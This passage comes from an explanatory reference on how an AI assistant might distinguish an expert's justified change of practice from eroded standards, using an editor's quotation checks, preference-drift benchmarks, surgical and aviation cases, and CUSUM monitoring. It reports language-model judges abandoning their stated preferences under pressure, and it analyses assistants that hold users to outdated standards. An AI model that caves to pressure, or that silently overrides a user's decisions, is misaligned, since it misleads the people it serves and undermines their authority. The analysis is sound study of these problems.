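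| Leading question | What is wrong with it | Better question |
|---|---|---|
| "You don't need the clips any more, do you?" | It invites her to agree | "Here are some articles from last year and this autumn. What accounts for the difference?" |
| "Is that because the transcripts are so accurate now?" | It gives her a reason she may not have had | "What led you to work this way?" |
| "Have you been letting the checks slide?" | It invites her to defend herself, or to disown a good change | "What would you want to keep from each way of working?" |

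Once the editor has given a reason, the agent can ask whether she would teach the new practice to a junior colleague, and whether she would describe it to the people she quotes. Christman argues that in public deliberation, people owe each other sincere reasons that could appeal to others as well as themselves. The editor may find "nobody has complained yet" harder to say to someone whose words she is about to print than to herself.

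The agent learns more from asking whether the expert would disclose the practice than from asking whether she would teach it. Banja found that senior hospital staff passed their deviations on to newcomers, so people will teach a bad habit once everyone around them shares it. But a "no" to either question can have an innocent explanation. The editor with the trained ear might want a junior colleague to open every clip because the colleague hasn't yet developed that ear. Crile's teacher Jones kept quiet about a treatment he may have had good reason to use. The agent should ask why the expert would not teach or disclose the practice, and give most weight to an answer such as "it would look bad".

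It should also ask what would make her go back to checking the clips. An editor who skips them because the transcripts are accurate should be able to name something, such as a change of software or a noisy recording. If nothing would, her stated reason probably isn't why she has stopped checking, and her approval of the change may be like the willing addict's.

Finally, the agent should ask her the main questions again when she is no longer under pressure, preferably without reminding her of her earlier answers. One of the practitioners who graded a language model gave grades they did not believe in to stay consistent with their earlier ones, and an editor who is reminded of her earlier answers may do the same.

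The agent may be easily led too. Wu had language models judge AI answers, then explicitly pressed them to give up the preference they had just stated. Across thirteen models, the median rate of giving in was 91.4%. Newer models may be firmer, but an agent could still abandon an accurate account of the editor's earlier practice because she insists she never worked that way. In a related test, removing the models' earlier reasoning made four of the fifteen significantly more likely to accept a false statement of what they had chosen. It would therefore be sensible for an agent to keep a dated note of the earlier standard, with examples and any reasons she gave for it, and to consult the note during the conversation.

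### Two answers from the editor

Suppose the assistant raises the matter the day after an issue goes to press. In the version where the editor passes, she says that a quotation must match what the person said, and that for most articles she now relies on the transcript to check this. The log doesn't surprise her. She explains that most of last year's 12 corrections came from reporters' handwritten notes, which they no longer use. Before relying on the transcripts, she compared one quotation from each of 50 machine transcripts with the recording and found no errors. She has told the managing editor and would tell anyone she quotes. She would go back to the clips if the magazine changed its software. A month later she gives the same account, and she can produce the list of the 50 she checked.

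She clearly endorses the change and gives a reason that others can examine, but this doesn't prove that the quotations are accurate. If the transcripts garbled 3% of quotations, the rate at which she used to make corrections, she would have had a 22% chance of finding no errors in fifty (0.97⁵⁰). She would need to check about a hundred and find no errors to rule out a rate that high with 95% confidence. She has reason to rely on the transcripts, but a larger comparison would make it much stronger.

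In the version where she fails, she says at once that she checks every quotation against the recording. She is startled when the assistant shows her the autumn's articles. She then says that transcripts are very good these days and that nobody has complained anyway, though she has never compared a transcript with a recording. She would not want a junior colleague to work this way and would rather not mention it to the people she quotes. Asked again in a quiet week, she says she wants to resume the checks.

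Her remark about the transcripts sounds much like the reason in the passing version, so an agent that recorded only the reason might score the two answers alike. But in the failing version she made the remark only after seeing the log, and it contradicts the standard she had just described. She had not tested it, and she dropped it once she had time to think.

### What a pass or a fail justifies

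Christman distinguishes two kinds of authority people can have when they speak for themselves. Someone may have authority because she knows her own mind best, or because it is her place to say what she is committed to, even if she misunderstands her motives. He thinks citizens need only the second kind for their endorsement of political principles to count. An expert's endorsement can be treated in much the same way. The editor has the authority to say which standard she now holds, but she can be wrong about why she changed it, and her approval does not affect whether the transcripts are accurate.

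If she passes, the agent is justified in treating the change as hers rather than a possible oversight, but not in assuming the new standard is sound. Urban could probably have answered all these questions satisfactorily in the 1950s, yet his larger operation turned out to work no better than the usual one. An expert's endorsement also doesn't replace the consent of people who bear the risk, such as a surgeon's patients or the people an editor quotes.

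If the expert fails this check, the agent is justified in not learning her recent practice as her preference. The failure doesn't show that the old practice was better, because she may have slipped into something harmless or even useful. If she fails only because she can't say what she does instead, the agent doesn't yet know whether the change is hers, and it should test her work before treating the change as erosion.

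## The cost of an AI agent that keeps an expert's old standard

If an editor finds good reason to stop checking every quotation but her AI assistant keeps doing it, the assistant is holding her to an old standard. This can happen even if nobody told it to be cautious, because the way an agent learns or stores information can be enough to make it keep applying an old standard.

### How an agent freezes a standard

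The simplest way for an AI agent to learn an expert's standard is to learn it once and stop. The Duke system, which researchers tuned to ratings from a single survey, was such a snapshot model. A snapshot model can be accurate when its training ends and become less accurate every month as the expert's standard changes, because its behaviour stays the same.

An agent that keeps learning can still follow outdated instructions saved in its notes. Suppose the editor told her assistant in March to line up the clips for every article, and it saved the instruction. By autumn she no longer wants the clips, but she has no particular reason to remember the note and cancel it. If she later says "the transcript will do", the assistant may save that too, then retrieve whichever note better matches the wording of its next task, even if it is the older one.

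A designer worried about erosion might also let the agent adopt stricter standards automatically but treat every loosening as suspect. That rule would have kept Crile doing radical mastectomies. It would also let random errors make the agent too strict. Suppose an agent estimates the quality an expert requires ten times in a year, with the typical error of 1.585 points found in the Duke scores. If her standard never changes and the errors follow a bell curve, the highest of the ten estimates will be too high by about 1.54 × 1.585, or 2.4 points, on average. An agent that only raises its standard will end the year demanding that much more than she does.

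### Nine hundred old articles and a hundred new ones

Averaging can also make an agent keep an old standard. Suppose the assistant has a record of 1,000 articles, and the editor opened the clips for the first 900 but for none of the last 100. An agent that gives every article equal weight will conclude that she wants the clips 90% of the time, so it will keep preparing them. At 300 articles a year, she would have to leave the clips unopened for another 800 articles, or more than two and a half years, before the record was evenly split.

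The usual remedy is to give recent examples more weight. If each article counts for 1% less than the one after it, the share of the total weight on the latest *n* articles is approximately

1 − 0.99^*n*

The 100 new articles now carry 63% of the weight. The new practice would have outweighed the old one after 69 articles, in under three months.

The assistant would learn a lapse just as fast, for example if the editor skipped the clips for 69 articles during a hectic election season.

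Giving recent decisions more weight can also make an agent forget standards that haven't changed. Suppose the editor always sends an article to a lawyer if it accuses someone of a crime, and about one article in 200 does. If the agent learns only from the latest 100 articles, there is a 61% chance (0.995¹⁰⁰) that none of them contains such an accusation.

Gangadharaiah and Narayanaswamy (2026) studied both freezing and forgetting in *PEARL*, using ratings that 1,500 people had given to chatbots' answers. They trained a model to pick the answer each person would rate highest, then reversed some people's ratings, so that their favorite answers became their least favorite. On a scale from 0 to 1, a frozen model scored 0.480 when three-quarters of people had changed, below the 0.537 for picking answers at random, because it kept choosing what people used to like. When only a quarter had changed,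 it still beat random choice, by 0.604 to 0.548. Real preferences seldom reverse completely, so this is an extreme test, but a model of a person's old preferences can evidently be worse than no information about that person.

With half the ratings reversed, a method that used only a sliding window of recent ratings scored 0.560, barely above the 0.542 for random choice. It apparently made no use of information about individual people, so forgetting may not be the only reason it did badly. Two versions of the researchers' own method offer a closer comparison. After a surprisingly wrong prediction, the full version lowers its confidence about the features of the answer that led to the error and keeps its confidence about the rest. It scored 0.641, against 0.616 for the version without this *selective forgetting*. An assistant built on the same principle could become less certain that the editor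 wants the clips while remaining confident that she wants dates verified.

### Assistants that miss a change nobody announces

Most modern assistants are language models that read a user's history rather than just counting examples. *HorizonBench* (Li, Paranjape and colleagues, 2026) tests how well such models track a user's changing preferences. It uses six months of generated conversations for each of 360 simulated users. Occasionally a life event changes two to five of a user's preferences, and the user mentions the event without stating the new preferences.

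One user likes Socratic discussion until she becomes a chief executive, then prefers direct frameworks. When she later asks whether it is better to be respected or liked, the model must choose the best of five replies. One of the wrong replies usually fits the user's old preference, which here is Socratic discussion.

To decide how often events should change preferences, the researchers surveyed 160 people over 13 weeks. Participants named an event they expected in the next two weeks, rated six preferences it might affect, and rated those preferences again afterwards. After 17.5% of 470 events, between two and five of the six ratings had moved by at least three points on a seven-point scale. Some of that movement may be chance, as it was when the Duke scientists rated the same idea twice. The main estimate leaves out cancelled events, which could have shown how often ratings move that far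 when nothing happens. Participants were also unusual, since 87% reported jobs in data annotation or AI training.

Li and colleagues tested 25 models. If a model's mistakes were spread evenly over the four wrong replies, 25% of those mistakes would match the old preference. The average was 29.2%, and every model was above 25%. The most accurate model, Claude Opus 4.5, answered 52.8% of all questions correctly.

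This is good evidence that models lean towards outdated preferences, but on the full benchmark they lean only slightly. On average, models answered about 25% of the questions about changed preferences correctly. If 29.2% of their other answers matched the old preference, they chose it on roughly 22% of these questions, and a random guesser would choose it on 20%. They also answered only 27.9% of questions about *unchanged* preferences correctly, so most of their failures had nothing to do with change. (Accuracy is low partly because the researchers removed questions that models could answer without the history.)

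The models leaned more strongly toward the old preference in some other versions of the test. When the user had expressed the preference within the previous two weeks, the old preference accounted for 47.7% of wrong answers, so the age of the evidence does not fully explain the errors. In two of the three sets of histories, models were less accurate when the new preference appeared more often than the old one.

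Some of the answers scored as wrong may also be reasonable. A new chief executive, for example, might still enjoy a Socratic discussion. For 60 questions, the researchers showed three people the old preference and the conversation about the event, and asked which of five preferences the user now held. At least two of the three picked the intended preference for 86.7% of the questions, and all three did for 70%.

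The most effective remedy was to have the user state the change. On 200 questions, two newer models, GPT-6 Astra and Gemini 4 Argon, scored 27% and 58% when given only the relevant conversations, no better than with the full history. Adding one sentence in which the user stated the new preference raised the scores by 22 and 11 percentage points. This suggests that the models had trouble inferring the new preference from the event, even when they had all the evidence.

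Searching the history for relevant messages did not solve this. Claude Opus 4.5's accuracy on changed preferences fell from 52.1% with the full history to between 40% and 43% with only ten selected messages. One common search method found the conversation about the event for 18.5% of questions, while a random selection of the same size would have found it for 22.1%. A conversation about becoming chief executive doesn't mention Socratic discussion, so a search for messages resembling the question is likely to miss it. An assistant looking for the editor's views on audio clips could also miss the message in which she told reporters about the new transcription software.

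### Agents that remember the wrong things

*VitaBench 2.0* (Chen, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tests agents that have to act as well as answer. They order food, book hotels and run other errands for 56 simulated users, with 10 to 20 tasks for each. On average, about 36 preferences appear, 7.5 disappear and 4.8 change over a user's history. The agent has to infer these preferences from past orders, searches and conversations, about a fifth of which are misleading or irrelevant.

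The best model's average success rate was 50.3%, and it succeeded in all four attempts on 33.7% of tasks. These scores reflect every kind of failure, including the use of outdated preferences, so they don't show how common freezing is. When the researchers told the agents what each user currently preferred, scores improved but stayed near or below 53%. Much of the difficulty is therefore in acting on preferences rather than keeping track of them.

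One user's history shows how an agent can keep an old standard. She switches from spicy food to light Cantonese dishes in March. In June, a memory that searches for similar past records returns her old orders for hotpot and hot-and-sour noodles. Later in the year she gives up pork, and the search returns orders for pork-trotter hotpot. A memory that the agent rewrites after each batch of new records does better, because it contains an explicit note that she has stopped eating spicy food.

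The searching memory also missed a standard she still held. She wanted deliveries only from shops rated at least 4.3, but when she asked for a dessert, the search found records about desserts and nothing about ratings, so the agent ordered from a shop rated 4.0. For this user, the rewritten memory scored 0.18 higher over 20 tasks, but rewriting does not solve the problem in general. The best model scored 0.454 with a rewritten memory and 0.503 when it could read the whole history.

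*Learning Personalized Agents from Human Feedback* (Liang, Kruk and colleagues, 2026) compares ways for users to correct their agents. Each agent learns from a simulated user with one set of preferences, which the researchers then replace with another. For example, a user whose favourite drink was Coke now prefers Sprite. After the agent has had more time to learn, the researchers test it on new tasks without help from the user. The table gives the percentage of these tasks that agents completed correctly.

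| How the agent learns | Household tasks, before the swap | Household tasks, after | Shopping, before the swap | Shopping, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Keeps no memory | 32.3 | 44.8 | 27.8 | 27.0 |
| Asks before acting | 54.1 | 35.7 | 34.4 | 56.0 |
| Users correct it after mistakes | 67.9 | 68.3 | 38.9 | 66.9 |
| Both | 70.5 | 68.8 | 41.3 | 70.3 |

In the household tasks, an agent that could only ask before acting ended up doing worse than one with no memory. It asked when it was unsure, but once it had recorded that someone liked Coke, it was no longer unsure and stopped asking. In the shopping tasks, however, the same kind of agent improved after the swap, though it still did worse than agents that users could correct.

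Liang and colleagues also give a mathematical argument for correcting an agent after it makes mistakes. If a user's preferences change *K* times over *T* tasks, the expected number of errors is proportional to *T* for an agent that gets no feedback on its mistakes. An agent that updates its memory after the first mistake following each change makes about *K* errors, provided nothing else is unclear. This assumes that the user notices the first mistake and that one correction reveals the new preference, but an editor who finds an unwanted audio clip in her folder might just ignore it.

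### What these tests count as success

In all these studies, the researchers decide what the new preference is and count it as correct. The studies therefore test whether an agent keeps following an old preference, but not whether it adopts a standard that has eroded. An agent that immediately copied every change could score very well.

This is reasonable for most of the preferences they simulate. Someone who switches from Coke to Sprite has not let her standards slip, and an agent has no reason to keep bringing her Coke. But a quotation can be wrong regardless of what the editor prefers. If she had simply forgotten about the clips, the assistant would be marked wrong on a test scored this way for continuing to check them.

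HorizonBench also rewards a model for inferring a new preference that the user never stated. An assistant that did this for an expert might reason that the editor, who has been promoted and is busy, will want fewer checks, and it might lower the standard before she does. A benchmark for experts' assistants would need to include histories in which some changes are lapses and the old standard is still the right answer.

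### Old rules and old training in medicine

Hospitals offer a precedent for stored instructions in *clinical decision support*, software that applies fixed rules to patients' records and warns or reminds doctors. *Where Does Responsibility Lie?*, a legal article about flaws in these systems, says their effects are generally positive, including fewer medication errors. But it quotes a 2016 analysis by Wright and others, who found signs that malfunctions were "widespread" and that hospitals' checks were inadequate to catch them before they reached users.

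*Clinical decision support malfunctions related to medication routes* (Wright, Nelson and colleagues, 2022) describes nine later cases of alerts that appeared when they shouldn't have or failed to appear when they should. A common cause was a faulty list of the routes by which patients take a drug. For instance, if a rule about drugs that act throughout the body also covers skin creams, doctors will get warnings they don't need.

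Those rules had errors in their definitions. A rule that was sound when written but is now outdated may be even harder to find, because it works as its designers intended and testing the software would show no fault. Someone has to compare the rule with current medical evidence, just as someone has to compare an assistant's stored note with what the editor now wants.

The evidence behind medical rules also goes out of date. Systematic reviews gather and assess the research on a medical question, and Shojania and colleagues (2007) found that important new evidence could appear within a few years of their publication. An agent that took its standard from a review or guideline could therefore be using an outdated one even if the expert it works for never changed her mind.

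People can keep old standards too. Choudhry and colleagues (2005) reviewed research on doctors' experience and the quality of their care, and many of the studies found that doctors who had practised longer gave worse care. One proposed explanation is that, like a snapshot model, these doctors kept the standards they had learned in training while medicine changed.

But the pattern has other possible explanations. Older doctors may once have met current standards and let them slip, or they may have lost some skill. A study that measures quality by adherence to current guidelines will also rate doctors lower when they depart from those guidelines for good reason. The review is evidence that experience doesn't protect professionals from falling behind, but it can't establish how often they do so because they kept an old standard.

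### Who pays for a frozen standard

The most direct harm is worse work. The benchmarks measure this, although only with simulated users or artificially reversed ratings. If the editor's assistant holds up each article until it has needlessly checked the recordings, she may lose time she now spends on structure, and readers will see the structural mistakes she would have caught.

The editor also loses time correcting the assistant. Liang and colleagues recorded the share of tasks on which simulated users gave any feedback, which is a rough measure of this burden. It doesn't measure minutes or irritation, and simulated users don't tire of repeating themselves. If the editor handled 400 quotations a year and spent 30 seconds dismissing a query about each, she would lose only about three hours and twenty minutes. She might well decide that changing the assistant's settings isn't worth the trouble,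 so she could keep dismissing the same query for years.

She may also lose some authority over her own standard. Reporters who receive requests for recordings from her assistant will assume that she insists on them. If she has told them that transcripts are enough, they will have two conflicting instructions that both seem to come from her. The benchmarks don't measure this harm. The argument for taking it seriously is that the standard is hers to set, and the assistant has in effect overruled her without saying so. This would matter even if the extra checks didn't harm the articles.

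Finally, the assistant's picture of the editor could pressure her to conform to it. If the assistant keeps presenting her as someone who checks every recording, she may start to feel that she ought to check every one. This too is an argument rather than a finding, though the choice-blindness experiments described earlier make it plausible.

She may also give in because objecting takes effort. If the clips are already open when an article reaches her, she might listen to a few, and the assistant would log this as further evidence that she wants them. It would then have even less reason to ask whether she had changed her mind.

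## Signals that separate revision from erosion, compared across the cases

To avoid copying the editor's lapses or keeping up checks she had good reason to drop, an agent needs evidence of whether a change is revision or erosion. The table compares eight changes of practice from earlier in this reference. "Unknown" means the published accounts don't settle the point.

| Who changed | What changed | Saved effort? | Reason recorded at the time? | Differed under observation? | Outcomes tracked? | Other safeguards added? | What settled the question |
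|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| NASA's engineers | Accepted growing damage to O-rings | Probably | Yes, in signed analyses | Unknown | Yes, by inspection | Some fixes to the joint | The Challenger accident |
| Bedford pilots | Skipped the flight control check | Yes, a little | None known | Probably | Recorded, but nobody looked | None known | The crash, and flight data read against the manual |
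| George Crile | Did smaller breast operations | Probably | Yes, in print within 18 months | Unknown | Yes, for at least ten years | Yes, he removed nodes that later became enlarged | Randomised trials |
| Students on a mock ethics board | Rejected more ambiguous proposals | No | Unknown | Unknown | No | None known | Comparison with students whose mix of proposals stayed the same |
| Kidney-study participants whose choices grew simpler | Relied on fewer facts | Probably | No | Unknown | No, the patients were hypothetical | None known | Nothing so far |
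| Duke scientists | Scored an unchanged idea slightly higher, perhaps by chance | No | Unknown | Unknown | No | None known | Nothing so far |
| Two people grading a language model | Relaxed a rule about proper nouns | Unknown | Partly, by thinking aloud | Unknown | No | None known | Nothing so far |
| Polish endoscopists | Found fewer adenomas without AI | Unknown | None known | Unknown | Detection yes, later cancers unknown | An AI tool, on some days | Nothing so far |

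Only four of the eight questions have an answer, and each answer relied on evidence from outside the practitioner's own record, such as an accident, a manual, a trial or a comparison group. Even these answers are partial, since the trials could not show whether Crile had good reason to change in 1955.

### Saved effort and recorded reasons

Erosion usually makes work easier, so a change that saves effort is worth checking. Saved effort alone is weak evidence, though, because good revisions save effort too. Extra effort doesn't prove much either, as Urban's larger operation showed. It may help to find out where the saved time went. An editor who now spends it on structure has at least put it to use, but she could still be letting misquotations through.

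A reason recorded at the time of a change is better evidence than one given later, because people can invent explanations in good faith when asked. Crile published his reasons, while the Bedford pilots left none. But the presence or absence of a record isn't conclusive, since NASA's engineers also recorded a reason for each step, and Crile's teacher Jones may have had a good reason that he kept to himself.

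A change made for a good reason can also worsen practice. *Analysis of a cluster of surgical failures* (de Leval, Francois and colleagues, 1994) describes de Leval's own operations in London on newborns whose two main arteries were the wrong way round. After two babies died close together, he visited a hospital known for its low death rate and adopted some of its methods. He also began to give the drug phenoxybenzamine less often. Five of his next 13 patients died. His later analysis suggested that the drug had been protecting patients, and he warns surgeons against borrowing parts of another hospital's method.

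An agent should ask whether the recorded reason makes a testable claim and whether anyone has tested it. "The transcripts are accurate" is a testable claim, and the editor who compared fifty transcripts with the recordings had begun to test it.

### Practice under observation

People who think a shorter procedure is proper have little reason to hide it. People who do the full procedure only when somebody is watching probably still regard it as the standard. Among the people in the table, there is evidence of this only for the Bedford pilots, who probably did the control check in their simulator courses but hardly ever in the aircraft.

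The contract pilot who remembered the junior pilot's complete checks also told the NTSB that the junior pilot did not use a formal item-by-item checklist. So in front of an outsider, the junior pilot skipped the written list but still did the control check, which suggests he thought only the list was optional. But those flights were several years before the accident, and his standard may have changed in between.

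The same contrast can have other causes. An examiner may require the full procedure even from someone with good reason to shorten it, and most people take more care when watched. The absence of a contrast is also ambiguous, because the editor who has forgotten about the clips and the editor who has tested the transcripts would both leave the clips unopened with the managing editor in the room. An agent that logs an expert's work also observes her, so its record may show her at her most careful.

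### Tracked outcomes and new safeguards

Someone who changes a standard for a reason often wants to know whether the change worked. Crile and Urban both tracked their patients' survival for years, whereas nobody read the Bedford pilots' data card before the crash.

Measurement can look like this kind of checking even when nobody would act on the result. NASA's engineers inspected the O-rings and used the damage they found to widen the range they accepted. An agent should therefore find out whether the expert said beforehand what result would change her mind. It should also consider how often that result could occur, because disasters are too rare to teach one person much, while complaints and small failures are more frequent. Wiig and colleagues argue that hospitals should treat patients' complaints as early warnings about the whole service. At Morecambe Bay, an English hospital trust where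 an inquiry later found serious failures, families who complained often heard that theirs was an isolated case.

A person who drops a check for good reason may also replace it, as Crile did by watching for enlarged nodes. The replacement has to catch the same kind of failure as the old check, and the editor's extra work on structure does not. The replacement also has to work, and neither NASA's second O-ring nor the throttle link on the Bedford aircraft did. Both safeguards were already part of the design when the practice changed, so neither was a sign that anyone had thought about what the change would require.

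### Timing

A change that happens all at once after new evidence looks like a decision. Crile's switch in 1955, for example, followed studies that cast doubt on the radical operation. A practice that slips a little further each month as the workload rises looks more like erosion. NASA's acceptance of damage grew this way over several years.

But a trained ear also develops slowly, and a new publisher can suddenly cut the time an editor has for checking. De Leval's change was sudden and followed a visit to a better hospital, and some patients may have died because of it.

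Another signal is whether a change lasts. According to the NBAA, the share of business flights with no control check at all reached its lowest point, 0.91%, about five months after the Bedford crash and then rose again. An improvement that fades with the news looks more like a temporary increase in attention than a revised standard, although the data can't show whether the same crews relapsed.

### Dating a change with a cumulative sum chart

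An agent has to know roughly when a change began to compare it with events around it. A *cumulative sum chart*, or CUSUM, is a running total that rises when a step is missing and falls when it is present. Suppose the editor used to leave the clips unopened for 5% of articles, and the agent wants to know whether the rate has risen to 20%. Each article adds to the total the logarithm of how many times more likely the observation is at the 20% rate than at the 5% rate. *Risk-adjusted observed minus expected cumulative sum (RA O-E CUSUM) chart* gives this scoring, which is the usual one.

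score for an omission = ln(0.20 / 0.05) = +1.39

score when she opens the clips = ln(0.80 / 0.95) = −0.17

new sum = the larger of 0 and (old sum + score)

It takes about eight articles with opened clips to cancel one omission. The sum can't fall below zero, so a long careful period can't hide a later decline. In this example the agent raises an alarm when the sum passes 4.

| Article | Clips | Sum afterwards |
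|---|---|---|
| 40 | Opened | 0 |
| 41 | Not opened | 1.39 |
| 42 and 43 | Opened | 1.04 |
| 44 | Not opened | 2.43 |
| 45 | Opened | 2.26 |
| 46 | Not opened | 3.64 |
| 47 to 50 | Opened | 2.96 |
| 51 | Not opened | 4.34 (alarm) |

The sum was last at zero after article 40, so the best estimate is that the change began with article 41. The estimate can be off by several articles in either direction, because a chance omission just before the real change will make the sum start rising too early.

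The chart gives the agent a date to investigate, but not the reason for the change. The sums would be the same whether the editor had finished testing the transcripts on the day she edited article 40 or her deputy had gone on leave that week. To look for the reason, the agent can check the editor's messages, the staff rota and the software updates from around that time.

*Risk-Adjusted Monitoring of Binary Surgical Outcomes* (Steiner, Cook and Farewell, 2001) points out that a chart of this kind will always raise an alarm eventually, even if nothing has changed. The designer can only choose how long that takes on average. With a limit of 4 and a steady omission rate of 5%, the editor's assistant would trigger a false alarm about once every thousand articles, which is more than three years at 300 articles a year. If the rate jumped to 20%, the alarm would come after about 27 articles on average,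 or roughly a month. A lower limit would shorten both intervals.

The result also depends on the rate that the designer treats as normal. If an agent had used the manual as its guide and expected the Bedford pilots to miss a complete control check on only 5% of flights, this chart would have raised an alarm by the sixth recorded takeoff. If it had taken the pilots' early flights as normal, it would have seen no deterioration. *Development of a Charting Method to Monitor the Individual Performance of Surgeons* (Duclos, Carty and colleagues, 2012) charts nerve injuries by two French thyroid surgeons. The one in his second year of practice triggered a warning after 11 operations when judged against the average, but he did better than expected for someone with his experience. The surgeon with eight years' experience looked good against the average but poor against surgeons with similar experience.

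### One surgeon's 104 operations

De Leval's own record shows how such a chart works on real results. He did 104 of these operations between 1987 and 1993. One of the first 52 babies died, then seven of the next sixteen, and then one of the last 36. If the true death rate had been 5%, the chance of seven deaths in sixteen operations would have been about six in a million. That figure somewhat overstates the case against chance, because de Leval and colleagues picked out those sixteen after seeing where the deaths fell.

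They afterwards applied an older form of the cumulative sum chart, which has sloping limits instead of a floor at zero. At patient 59, it would have given an 80% warning that his death rate had risen above 2%, and at patient 64, a 95% warning. They also tried counting *near misses*, operations in which the baby had to go back on the heart–lung machine after an attempt to take it off. With deaths and near misses counted together, the two warnings would have come at patients 49 and 59, the first of them before the cluster of deaths began.

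The chart did not identify the cause. De Leval and colleagues looked at the babies' anatomy, the surgical methods, the staff, and whether de Leval had spent the previous night doing transplants. Lack of sleep showed no association with the deaths. The reduced use of phenoxybenzamine seemed to account for about half of the added risk in the middle third of the series. They took the unexplained half as a sign that de Leval's performance had declined, but they inferred this by elimination, so an unrecorded factor could also be responsible. After patient 68, de Leval retrained by copying another surgeon's method down to its smallest details, and the deaths almost stopped. That improvement is consistent with either an earlier decline in his performance or a fault in his previous method.

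A surgeon's death rate measures results, whereas the editor's chart tracks whether she performs a step. Omissions are usually much more common than disasters, so they are easier to chart. Steiner and Woodall (2016), in *Debate*, found in simulations that cumulative sum charts detect changes better than a simpler running display, but are still slow when failures are rare. In one simulation, the death rate was 2% instead of the expected 1%, and only 32% of the charts were over the limit at patient 200.

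An alarm is a reason to look for a cause. *Facing up to surgical deaths*, a commentary on monitoring surgeons, says that any suspicion of poor performance is enough to raise an alarm, but disciplining someone requires near certainty.

### Steps skipped only when tired or late

Once an agent has found a change, it can check when the person skips the step. If the editor stopped opening clips because the transcripts are accurate, that reason applies equally on quiet days and press nights. If she skips them mainly on press nights, time pressure is the more likely cause. The NTSB associates errors of omission with interruptions, distractions, time pressure, divided attention and complacency.

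The clearest example among the earlier studies is the group of Montreal endoscopists whose detection rate with AI fell during the day. The Bedford pilots show the limits of this signal. They omitted the check on nearly every flight, so tiredness could hardly explain the habit. *Real Aviation Video* (2015), which reprints the NTSB's findings, lists fatigue among the factors that played no part in the crew's performance. But a lapse that begins under pressure can become a habit that continues without it, and the pilots' practice was probably still erosion.

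Selective skipping can also be sensible if the editor decided in advance which check to drop when time is short. Press-night articles may also be a different kind, such as short news items with a single quotation from a press release. The agent should therefore compare articles of the same kind and see whether the editor skips the check when risk is low or when workload is high. If she still opens the clips for noisy recordings and hostile interviews, however late it is, she is probably judging where the check matters.

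### When to trust unspoken expertise

Several of these signals would suggest erosion in the case of the editor with the trained ear, because she has recorded no reason for her change, the change was gradual, and it saves effort. An agent needs some other way to tell whether her skill could be real.

Daniel Kahneman had spent much of his career showing how intuition goes wrong, while Gary Klein had studied professionals whose intuition was impressively good. In *Conditions for Intuitive Expertise*, Kahneman and Klein (2009) agree that skilled intuition depends on two conditions. The environment must be regular enough to contain reliable cues, and the person must have had the chance to learn them through long practice with feedback that is "both rapid and unequivocal". A person's confidence is a poor guide to whether an intuition is skilled, because intuitions that come from skill feel the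 same as those that don't.

In one study, nurses in a neonatal intensive care unit could tell that a baby was developing a dangerous infection before the blood test came back positive, but at first they couldn't explain how. By asking them about particular babies, researchers identified the cues they were using. Some were not yet in the medical literature, and a few were the opposite of the signs of infection in adults. An assistant could use the same method with the editor, by asking what made her ring a reporter about one quotation and not another.

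Misleading feedback can produce false expertise. Kahneman and Klein retell the story of an early twentieth-century physician who had intuitions about which patients would develop typhoid. He checked them by feeling patients' tongues without washing his hands in between, so he infected the patients and his predictions came true. An expert can also be skilled at one part of a job but not another. The editor might be excellent at spotting an invented turn of phrase but no better than anyone else at noticing a wrong figure.

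By these conditions, the editor had a good chance to acquire the skill, because for years she formed an impression of a quotation and heard the recording minutes later. The Bedford pilots could have learned almost nothing about when it was safe to skip the control check, because the controls were free on every earlier recorded takeoff. Crile's feedback on survival took years to arrive, so his intuition about which operation saved lives deserved little trust without trials. The Duke scientists may wait years to find out whether an idea was any good, or never find out.

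Under these conditions, the editor's position also has a weakness. Since she stopped opening the clips, she no longer gets the feedback that trained her ear. Quotations she queries still get checked, but she learns about the misquotations she misses only if someone complains. Her skill may have been good enough to justify stopping and still become less reliable as reporters and software change. Opening a few clips at random each month would take little time and restore some of the feedback.

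### Combining the signals

Since no signal is decisive, an agent might try to combine the signals with Bayes' rule. The *likelihood ratio* of a signal is the probability of seeing it if the change is erosion, divided by the probability of seeing it if the change is a revision. A ratio above 1 favours erosion, and one below 1 favours revision.

The agent starts with the odds of erosion at 1, meaning it thinks erosion and revision equally likely, and multiplies them by the ratio for each signal. The starting odds and all the ratios in the table below are invented.

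| What the assistant observes | Invented likelihood ratio | Odds of erosion so far |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing yet | | 1 |
| The change saves the editor effort | 1.2 | 1.2 |
| No reason on record | 2 | 2.4 |
| She skips the clips mostly on press nights | 3 | 7.2 |
| She has begun to read each quotation against the transcript | 0.4 | 2.9 |

Odds of 2.9 correspond to a probability of about 74%. Suppose the assistant then gives her articles with known misquotations and she catches as many as she used to. If that result has a likelihood ratio of 0.1 (also an invented number), the probability of erosion falls to 22%. One direct test of her work can outweigh all the evidence the assistant had gathered by watching her.

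The multiplication is valid only if the signals are independent once we know whether the change is erosion or revision, and these signals are not. Busy people tend to write fewer notes, whatever their reasons for changing. Once the assistant knows that the editor skips clips when she is busy, the missing note may add no evidence. If its ratio falls from 2 to 1, the probability before the test is 59% instead of 74%. Recorded reasons and tracked outcomes also often occur together, as they did with Crile, so an agent that treats them as separate signals may count the same person's carefulness twice.

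The cases in the comparison can't provide real ratios because there are too few of them, and several are well documented only because they ended in disaster or in a famous vindication. An expert who quietly let a standard slip and never came to harm would probably not appear in such a table.

The starting odds matter as much as the signals. Given the same four observations, an assistant that initially put the probability of erosion at 10% would raise it to 24%, and one that started at 90% would raise it to 96%. None of the studies in this reference measures how often an expert's change of practice is erosion. The NBAA measured only how often crews failed to complete the control check, and its figure includes any crew that had good reason for a shorter one. To measure the rate of erosion, researchers would have to sample changes of practice as they occur, test the quality of work before and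 after each change, and ask the experts for their reasons before anyone knew how it had turned out.

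## Whether an agent should follow the change, flag it or hold the earlier standard

After watching the editor for some months, her assistant puts the probability that her standards have eroded at 74%. It can't use that probability alone to decide how to handle her next article, because wrongly following the change and wrongly holding her to the old standard harm different people to different degrees.

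### The case for each option

The argument for following the change is that the editor, not the assistant, is responsible for the magazine. She also knows things that aren't in the assistant's log, such as what the reporters told her over lunch about the new software. If the assistant required proof before adopting each change, she would have to justify to it decisions that are hers to make.

But her authority covers what she decides, and she may not have decided anything. If she forgot about the clips, her last decision on the subject was to check every quotation, and an assistant that copies her habit overrides that decision. *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* (Carroll, Foote and colleagues, 2024) gives a harder case, in which both choices are deliberate. Alice asks her AI assistant to help her eat better and to refuse any future request for unhealthy food.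 She later tells it to forget that and help her order fast food. Obeying would make her first instruction pointless, but refusing would take away her right to change her mind.

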